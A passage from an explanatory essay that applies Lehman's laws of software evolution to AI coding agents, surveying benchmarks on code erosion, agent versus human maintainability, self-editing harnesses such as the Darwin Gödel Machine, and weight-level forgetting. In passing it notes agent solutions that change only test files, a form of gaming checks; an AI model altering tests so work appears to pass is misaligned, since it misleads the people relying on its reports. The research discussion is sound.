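erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

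Suppose the museum's program has three functions:

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Lines | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price a ticket | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Issue a refund | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Take a booking | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the booking function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. An agent must now add group bookings. If it puts the new code inside the booking function, that function grows to 49 lines with a complexity of 15. Its mass becomes 105, and erosion rises to 105/141, or 0.74. If the agent instead writes a separate nine-line function with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to 72/120, or 0.60.

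In the second case the booking function is as hard to understand as before, so erosion has some of the same weakness as average complexity. Erosion also depends heavily on the threshold. If the agent split the original booking function into two halves with a complexity of 6 each, erosion would drop to zero, even if the halves were no easier to work with.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. In a 200-line program with 60 duplicated lines and 40 wasteful ones, with 20 lines counted in both groups, verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

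### More erosion, higher costs and more failures

Fifteen models took part, most of them in their makers' own harnesses. Erosion rose in 77% of their attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end.

In an extreme case, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote for one problem grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the options that a user types. By the last version, the agent had dropped the library and was handling each of seven options with its own pair of nearly identical branches, the same kind of duplication as the copied ticket function but on a larger scale.

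No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints carry forward, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. If we count only the new tests at each checkpoint, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of them. If we count only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows, it passed 66.8%.

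Across all models, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold between the first and the last. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the tests of stated behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

These last two figures are consistent with a rising maintenance burden, but the later checkpoints also differ from the earlier ones in other ways. The program is bigger, so there is more to read. The requests may also be harder, since a search that recognises the structure of code is harder to write than one that finds exact text. An agent that crashed partway through a problem also scored zero for the remaining checkpoints.

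Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several measures of the code predicted what happened at the next checkpoint:

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass and only weakly predicts what the next checkpoint will cost. Program length is a much better predictor. So the experiment is good evidence that agents let complexity grow when nobody asks them to control it, but weak evidence that this kind of complexity makes the next change harder.

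### Do people do any better?

Orlanski and colleagues also applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 versions of each. The latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 across the agents' checkpoints.

Human code also degraded, though less often. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects with enough history to compare (103 of 196), against 77% of the agents' attempts. The gap was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human projects and 75.5% of the agents' attempts.

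The speeds are harder to compare because they are measured over different intervals. Erosion rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint for agents and by 0.0053 per sampled version for people, but this fivefold difference has no clear meaning. Each agent checkpoint adds a whole new set of features to a program that started empty, while each human version is one of up to 30 samples from a project's life. At those rates, the total rise in erosion would be similar, about 0.18 over an eight-checkpoint problem and about 0.15 over 30 samples of a human project. The human projects took far longer, in many cases years, so agents probably do erode code faster for a given amount of work.

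The comparison may also be a little unfair to agents. Orlanski and colleagues based some of their patterns of wasteful code on habits they had seen in agents, so they might have missed equally wasteful human habits. They also looked at maintained projects, which leaves out human programs that decayed until their owners abandoned them.

### Asking for cleaner code

Three of the OpenAI models also tried the problems with two other instructions. The "anti-slop" instruction was to write clean, well-organised code and avoid a list of bad habits. The "plan-first" instruction was to plan before coding and refactor at the end.

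| Model | Instruction | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
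| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

A few sentences of instruction brought two of the models below the human average for erosion, so agents can write code that scores well. However, the anti-slop instruction listed several things the measures count, such as oversized functions and variables used only once. GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints when it wrote cleaner code, 18 instead of 29. We might expect more passes if clean code made later changes much easier, but eight checkpoints may be too few for the benefit to show.

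The instructions lowered the starting level of erosion but mostly did not change how fast it increased. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints under the anti-slop instruction. It also had the largest rise in cost, 25%. If all of the extra money went on upkeep, k in Belady and Lehman's budget would be about 0.25, and maintenance would take up about a fifth of the agent's spending. This is only a rough estimate of the cost of keeping an agent's code from eroding, because it comes from one run of one model.

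None of the agents had a checkpoint for cleaning up the code. From the second checkpoint on, even the anti-slop instruction told them to focus only on the new features. A human team that never had time to restructure its code would probably do badly too, so the results are a better description of agents whose managers neglect upkeep than of agents in general.

Newer models did not always do better. Under the standard instruction, scores for OpenAI's successive models fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's rose slightly, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7, as did those for Moonshot's Kimi. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models tested, so the scores may not apply to agents released after the first half of 2026.

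### Agents working on existing projects

Most programmers inherit code that other people wrote, and *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in the same situation. The benchmark, first called EvoClaw, reconstructs the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 "milestones", each a coherent piece of new functionality. An agent starts from the real project and works through that project's milestones in order, and all the agent's changes stay in the code.

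This benchmark has a control that SlopCodeBench lacks. The agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting each time from the project developers' own code. They scored over 80% that way, but the best score in the continuous version was 38%, by Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. The milestones were the same in both versions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

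The score combines recall, the share of the required tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 tests that passed before and should still pass. If an agent gets all 17 new tests to pass but breaks 30 of the old ones (fewer than one in 200), its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/48, or 37.5%, and its score is 55%. A program that scores 38% may therefore still mostly work.

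Deng and colleagues found that the stronger agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady pace, but their precision levelled off as they failed to stop old behaviour from breaking. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of all failures.

They also fitted each agent's cumulative score to the curve

y = a(1 − e^(−bx))

where x is progress through the milestones, a is a ceiling and b determines how fast the agent approaches it. If b is 0.1, each step adds about 10% less than the step before. Taken literally, the curve means that net progress eventually stops. But each project had only between 9 and 23 milestones, and a curve that fits so short a history is a poor guide to what happens later, as Belady and Lehman's formula for OS/360 was.

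Unrepaired faults seem to explain much of this decline, whereas law II is about code that has become hard to change, even if it works. An agent that promptly found and fixed its own faults might avoid most of the decline without writing tidier code.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave agents more help in finding faults. Their benchmark had 100 tasks, each based on an average of 233 days of a real Python project's history. One agent, the "architect", read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements. A second, the "programmer", then changed the code, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later release with 226 tasks.

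Most of the 20 models avoided breaking previously passing tests in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The prompts forbade both agents from running tests, so the programmer agent couldn't test its work before handing it over. Agents in ordinary use can usually run tests and would probably catch many of these mistakes.

Chen and colleagues reported that such breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of 20 models. This is weak evidence, since 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. More clearly, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026.

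Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on the tasks the agents solved. All 20 models scored worse than the humans on the maintainability index, a composite measure that includes cyclomatic complexity, and changed fewer lines. The researchers suggest that the extra human lines were an investment in better structure. That may be right, but their prompt told the programmer agent to make only the changes the requirements needed. An agent that obeys such an instruction won't do anti-regressive work, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could.

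### The same change on human and agent code

A fairer test of maintainability would start with two working versions of a program, one written by a person and one by an agent, and ask for the same change to each. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned, and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests the original code had passed. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent code.

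Agents usually did worse on agent code. Their success rate was lower in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of tasks from professional projects. The unweighted average across all 16 was a drop of about four points.

The four-point gap is far smaller than the gap of more than 40 points in SWE-Milestone. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the agents in the newer test had rewritten only three or four functions on average, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the filter removed agent code with faults that the existing tests could detect, and most of the gap disappeared. This fits the idea that the faults agents leave behind hinder their later work more than code that is hard to change.

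Patel and colleagues also looked for what distinguished cases where the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Traditional measures such as cyclomatic complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked inputs and handled errors. For example, the museum's original ticket function might reject a negative age, while the agent's version treats it as a child's. If no existing test covers this, both versions pass, but a later change that relies on the rejection works only with the original.

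That is close to the undocumented safeguard in Treude's payment service. It also suggests a possible bias in the experiment. The tests for the follow-on task came from developers working with the human version, so the tests may depend on how that version handles errors. An agent's version could then fail them without being harder to maintain.

### Agent-written code in real projects

Benchmarks compress a program's development into a few hours, whereas two studies followed agent-written code after developers had accepted it into open-source projects. Both studies drew on AIDev, a large collection of code contributions by agents, so they are not independent.

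*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often as the human files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 changes, only 9% fewer than the 1,695 made to the human files. Changes to the agents' files also tended to affect a smaller part of the file, and 12% of them were bug fixes, compared with 17% for the human files.

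Fewer changes to the agents' code don't show that it was better, because the number of changes doesn't measure how hard they were. A file that needs two eight-hour changes takes more work than one that needs ten one-hour changes. Sawada and colleagues also point out that some of the files may hardly be in use, and that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand. A badly decayed file could therefore have few changes because developers avoid it.

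The two groups of files may also have differed from the start, because people may give agents simpler, more self-contained jobs that would need less upkeep whoever did them. Some upkeep also happens before a file enters the project. Sawada and colleagues cite a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that 9.9% of the methods (functions belonging to a class) in agents' contributions were deleted during review.

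People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files. Some may have used AI assistance that the records don't show, so the share of unaided human work is probably lower. But because humans did most of the maintenance, we can learn little from these files about how code fares when agents do all of it.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether agents' code is "disposable", meaning that developers accept it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. The study followed nearly 649,000 lines in 215 projects until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025, and found that agents' code was not disposable. When every contribution counted equally, people modified agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines. When every line counted equally, so that a few huge contributions dominated, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

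The result also depended on the agent. Lines from assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, lasted longer than human lines, while lines from Devin, which works more independently, lasted about as long as human ones. Rahman and colleagues found that agent and human code were changed for almost the same mix of reasons, with bug fixes making up 36% of changes to agent code and 33% of changes to human code. Sawada and colleagues' finding about bug fixes was different, so neither finding is strong evidence.

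A line can also survive because the program is too rigid for anyone to risk changing it. To measure the maintenance burden, researchers have to look at whole projects and how fast they develop. Sawada and colleagues describe one such study, in which He and colleagues found that projects sped up sharply after adopting coding agents, but that code complexity then rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30%. The gain in speed was temporary. This resembles the second team in Belady and Lehman's budget, which gets ahead by skipping upkeep and slows down later as a result.

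*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test directly whether technical debt builds up faster when agents change the code. The team has published its design and hypotheses but no results yet. They will draw on the histories of 450 mature open-source projects, have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, and compare how quickly debt grows from release to release. For each fix, the agent will start from the code as it stood just before the human change. If people have maintained the code up to that point every time, the study may miss how much an agent's own earlier decisions make its later work harder.

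## What happens when an agent edits the software that runs or trains it?

In those experiments, the agents worked on programs they didn't depend on. When an agent edits its own harness, a bad change can also make the agent worse at making the next one. Some research systems now edit their own harnesses repeatedly and have raised their scores on coding tests, but scores alone are weak evidence of whether a harness is getting harder to change. Better evidence comes from a harness that people maintain. Much of the recent evidence about training software is one company's account of itself.

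### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system edits only its harness, not its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. At first the editing tool can only overwrite a whole file. Each round then has five steps:

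1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
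5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent, because it has explored that agent less.

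The run produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds and took about two weeks and $22,000. The score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a specific piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

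The Polyglot gain looked larger during the run, when the score on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 14% to 38%. The highest scorer among many agents is probably both good and lucky, and the full test removed some of the luck. The SWE-bench figure comes from 200 tasks and may be a little high for the same reason.

The starting harness was also deliberately crude. OpenHands, a human-designed harness, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly caught up with human designers. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

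### Did its harness become harder to change?

The harness grew. Zhang and colleagues published the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent. One edit, which makes the agent try again if its solution is empty or changes only test files, lengthened the main file from 203 lines to 276. Another, which lets the agent view part of a file, lengthened the editing tool from 155 lines to 212. The agents also removed some code when a third edit replaced the old overwrite command with a more precise one.

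The first of these edits also contains a small fault. It treats a file as a test only if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". Many projects keep tests in deeper folders, so the check misses files such as "sklearn/tests/test_base.py". None of the five tests the agent wrote for the check includes such a path. Selection by score will remove a fault like this only if it makes the agent fail enough tasks, so faults that rarely matter can accumulate.

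Zhang and colleagues report that only 51.3% of the new agents produced by self-modification could still edit code. They give this share for the whole run, not by generation, so it doesn't show whether later edits broke this ability more often. Better agents tended to cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

Most of the money probably went to testing. Running an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so if the roughly 41 agents that could still edit code were all tested on 60 tasks, their tests cost about $14,000 of the $22,000. This expense depends on the price of the test tasks and would arise even if the harness never became more complex.

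Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for a high-impact improvement to the agent's coding ability and set aside no round for simplifying the code. The experiment resembles SlopCodeBench in this lack of planned upkeep, but they did not measure complexity or compare the effort of early and late edits.

Lehman might not have expected his laws to apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It has no users and its tasks never change, so it lacks the feedback from real use that makes a program E-type. Its fixed tasks are typical of the field. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard.

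### Branching from older versions

Zhang and colleagues also ran three variants of the system for comparison:

| Which version is edited, and by whom | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any version in the archive, by itself | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The best version so far, by itself | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Any version in the archive, by the original agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
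| The latest working version, by itself | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The single line of descent in the last row made almost no progress. That variant discarded agents that could no longer edit code, but it kept agents that had only got worse. If an agent that solves 40% of tasks edits itself and drops to 30%, the 30% agent has to make the next edit, and it may well be worse at editing too. With an archive, the system can return to the 40% agent, or continue from the 30% agent in case the edit proves useful later. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops, and a system that always edited its best version would not have continued from them.

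With an archive, each agent also contains fewer past edits. In the single line, 32.5% of 80 edits succeeded, so the final version contained about 26 edits. With an archive of 41 agents and parents picked at random, a new agent would contain only about four earlier edits on average. The actual selection rule favours high scorers, so the best agents probably contained more. Still, 80 rounds with an archive are a much weaker test of accumulated complexity than 80 successive edits to one program.

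The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the cheaper variants cost about $10,000 each. But three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the single line on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

Software in real use is harder to roll back. If the museum returns to a version of its program that predates annual passes, people who have bought passes can't get in. An agent with users could still use an archive to undo yesterday's mistake, but going back a year would mean losing a year of features, some of which other people's work now depends on.

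### Later self-editing systems

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, picks parents differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that it rates an agent by the combined results of its "clade", meaning the agent's whole line of descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks and its clade solves 30%, while agent B solves 30% and its clade solves 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour B. For each clade, it randomly draws a success rate from the range that fits the clade's results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw, so clades with few results still get a chance.

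The success rate of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, is closer to Lehman's concern than the agent's own score, because a harness that has become hard to improve should have descendants that perform poorly. The system would then tend to abandon that harness without anyone measuring its complexity. But descendants can also perform poorly because the remaining tasks are too hard for the model, and the clade's success rate doesn't distinguish the two causes or show how much the harness has grown.

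*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also mentions a successor called Group-Evolving Agents, which repaired bugs in its own framework in 1.4 iterations. This figure directly measures one kind of upkeep, but testing Lehman's second law would require checking whether similar repairs take longer after fifty edits than after five.

*Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but lets the system edit more of itself. In the original, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for each improvement, and the agents couldn't change it. In the new system, one agent does the tasks, another modifies agents, and the system can also edit the modification procedure. This could speed up improvement, but a fault in the modifying agent may become visible only in the agents it produces.

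### A harness that people maintain

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Lehman's question on a harness. It tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from Alibaba, running each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. Any change in the results therefore had to come from the harness or from chance.

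The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. But the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest two causes: the opening instructions had grown by about 8%, and the model took 18% more turns. Harnesses like this resend the whole conversation at each turn, so the cost rises roughly with the square of the number of turns. Together the two changes would raise the cost by about 50% (1.18² × 1.08 = 1.50). Longer tool outputs, or a few very long runs, may account for the rest.

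One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release but solved the same share of tasks. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which did not check token use.

An agent that maintains its own harness has to work through that harness, so if each task takes more tokens, maintenance does too. With a budget of 100 million tokens, the early releases of Qwen Code could attempt about 256 tasks, while the latest could attempt about 150.

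Despite the flat scores, the developers may have made useful changes that the test didn't measure. One release added 4,740 lines to support other human languages, which may matter a lot to users but wouldn't help fix Python bugs. A test with 50 tasks could also miss a small improvement. The experiment didn't measure how much work each change took, so it is stronger evidence that running costs rose than that the code became harder to change.

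Coding harnesses show some signs of the maintenance burden. Across five of them, bug fixes made up roughly 30% of commits (recorded changes to the code). That is similar to the rough estimate of the burden for the late 1970s, though a commit can be any size. One harness, OpenCode, had accumulated nearly 4,000 unresolved issues in less than a year. For Qwen Code, releases that deleted more code tended to use fewer tokens. That could be a benefit of anti-regressive work, or the developers may have removed features that used a lot of tokens.

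Other research confirms that a bigger or costlier harness isn't always better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness led consistently, though their token use differed. But improving a harness can help a lot when it is limiting the model. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness while severely limiting how much text the model could see at once. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the better configuration and 43 with the other. When the limit was much larger, the two configurations had similar results on those tasks.

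### Do instruction files accumulate clutter?

Part of a harness is ordinary prose. Many projects have a file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that gives coding agents the project's conventions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 22,854 popular GitHub projects, 26.3% of which contained instructions for agents.

Such a file could deteriorate as the software changes. Say an agent breaks the museum's voucher function, so a developer adds the line "ticket prices must be whole numbers". A year later the museum rewrites the function and starts charging £9.50, but nobody deletes the line. The agent still reads it at the start of every session and may obey it. Treude and Baltes call stale instructions of this kind "context rot".

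*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 projects and reports that developers actively maintain these files and make substantive edits to them. According to *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), the files change mostly through frequent small additions. Clutter would accumulate this way, but a growing file may just contain more useful instructions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in when or how often developers changed their AGENTS.md files, and most changes seemed to fine-tune existing instructions.

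In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to examine more than 10,000 changes to these files. They will sort the changes into corrections and enhancements, then measure the size, complexity and coupling of the code that agents write after each one. They have published the design but no results. They expect differences because an earlier study of 54 Java projects found that changes meant to improve the code consistently reduced cyclomatic complexity, while bug fixes tended to increase it.

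Instruction files can be expensive even before they become outdated. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the files raised the cost of running an agent by over 20% without generally improving its success rate. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that the files tend to reduce success. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study in which AGENTS.md files made agents faster and reduced their output. All of these experiments compared having a file with not having one. Researchers could test whether clutter builds up by giving the same agent the same tasks with a project's instruction file from each year.

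### Hidden debt in training software

Changes to training software are also harder to contain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, sums up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary software, information hiding can often keep a change within one part. A learning system mixes all its inputs together, so a change to one input affects how the model uses the others.

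Suppose the museum trains a model to predict visitor numbers from the weather forecast and advance bookings, which tend to be low on wet days. When the museum buys a more accurate forecast and retrains the model, the model relies more on the forecast and less on bookings. Its predictions then change on days with unusual bookings, even though nobody changed the bookings data. Changing the training settings or the choice of examples can have the same effect.

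Sculley and colleagues also warned about training one model to correct another's errors, because fixing the original model can then make the whole system worse. They observed that the learning code is often a small part of a real system, and that much of the rest is "glue code" for getting data in and out. They were writing from experience and did not estimate how quickly this kind of debt grows.

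The jump in Qwen Code's token use is a more recent, measured example of a similar problem, though in a harness. Changing how the tools presented their results altered the model's behaviour in a way that testing the tools alone would not detect. An AI that edited its own training software would have this problem on a larger scale, because it might have to train a new model to see an edit's effects.

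### What Anthropic reports about its own code

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The essay does not give a separate figure for training software, and people still direct and review the work.

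In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

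These figures suggest that each unit of useful output now involves at least twice as many lines of code. This inference is very loose because the poll covered different people and asked them to compare working with AI to working with no AI at all. The extra lines might be tests, tools that nobody would have had time to build before, or the kind of verbose code that agents wrote in SlopCodeBench. In any case, people or agents will have to maintain them.

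The evidence on quality is mostly opinion. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay, and the company expects it to be better within a year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. The success rate could also have risen because the models improved, even if the code was getting harder to work on.

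Anthropic describes two cases in which Claude did software upkeep. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In the other case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The first example suggests that AI can make neglected upkeep practical, and the second shows that a small change can still disrupt a large training system. Anthropic chose both examples, so they may not be typical.

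Anthropic also has a standard test in which Claude speeds up a small training program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions against reading these numbers as speedups of real training. Every model starts from the same code, and nobody has to change the result afterwards, so the test measures skill at editing training software but not whether those edits make later edits harder.

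Reviewing code has become a bottleneck because people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The essay doesn't report what share of effort, human or AI, goes into upkeep, or whether that share has risen as the code has grown.

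## Do the laws apply to a neural network's weights?

A harness and training software are code, so it is fairly clear what it would mean for them to become harder to change. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and some people doubt that weights age at all.

### The argument that networks do not rot

An unnamed commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post made the best case for this. The commenter thought ordinary software rots partly because of the languages people write it in. Most of the half-finished versions between one working program and the next don't run. If a programmer stops halfway through adding student discounts to the museum's ticket function, the function probably crashes.

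A small change to a network's weights usually leaves a network that still works, only slightly better or worse. Training can therefore move from an old task to a new one through a series of working networks, reusing whatever the two tasks have in common. The commenter also argued that most tasks share some information, so adapting an old system should take less work than starting again. If it doesn't, the problem is how the system stores information or the learning method.

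The replies on Overcoming Bias are unsigned, but the context suggests that Hanson wrote them. The writer accepts that networks have less architecture than ordinary programs but insists that they have some. The writer also points out that humans are excellent learners and still build systems that grow fragile, and that networks "haven't yet dealt with the kind of complex systems at issue here".

That last point is out of date, since language models now write most of Anthropic's code. But their weights are frozen while they work, and developers keep replacing them with new models. Their success doesn't show that a single network could keep adapting for years.

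The commenter's argument also doesn't account for cumulative damage. A network that still works after a small change may have lost a little of some other ability, and thousands of such losses could add up.

### What would complexity mean in weights?

Cyclomatic complexity can't detect such losses because it measures the code that runs the network, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications and doesn't change during training. The result is the same for random weights as for a capable chatbot. Counting connections doesn't help either, because training usually changes their strengths but not their number.

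A better counterpart is the difficulty of making one more change. This could be how much training a network needs to learn something new, or how much that learning damages its other abilities. An equivalent of law II would hold if either increased as changes accumulated.

Making the same change to early and late versions of a program takes human programmers a lot of work, but it is much easier with a neural network. Researchers can copy the weights at several points in training, make the same change to each copy and measure the result.

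### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp decline in a network's performance on old tasks after it learns new ones. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that training on new data can overwrite weights that the old tasks depended on. In language models, this often happens during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

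How much a model forgets varies a lot. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises earlier experiments, including one by Luo and colleagues in which continual fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 10%. Haque found that some models declined sharply while others barely changed. Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had skewed how the model infers which task it is doing, rather than erasing its abilities. For example, a model that the museum fine-tuned on complaints might answer a question about opening hours with an apology, even though its weights still encode the hours.

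Forgetting is a side effect of change, like the voucher function that broke when somebody added a discount. For an equivalent of law II to hold, these side effects must get worse with age. Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training (the long first stage of training on general text), and fine-tuned each copy on the same data.

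The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on a test of reasoning. After fine-tuning, it performed at the level of a copy pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

These copies came from a single training run whose learning rate (the size of each training step) changed over time, which might have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

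They explain this with a simplified network that learns one feature of its data at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but it also gives noise something new to damage. If d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise, the extra damage is about 2dγ²σ, so the net change in error is roughly

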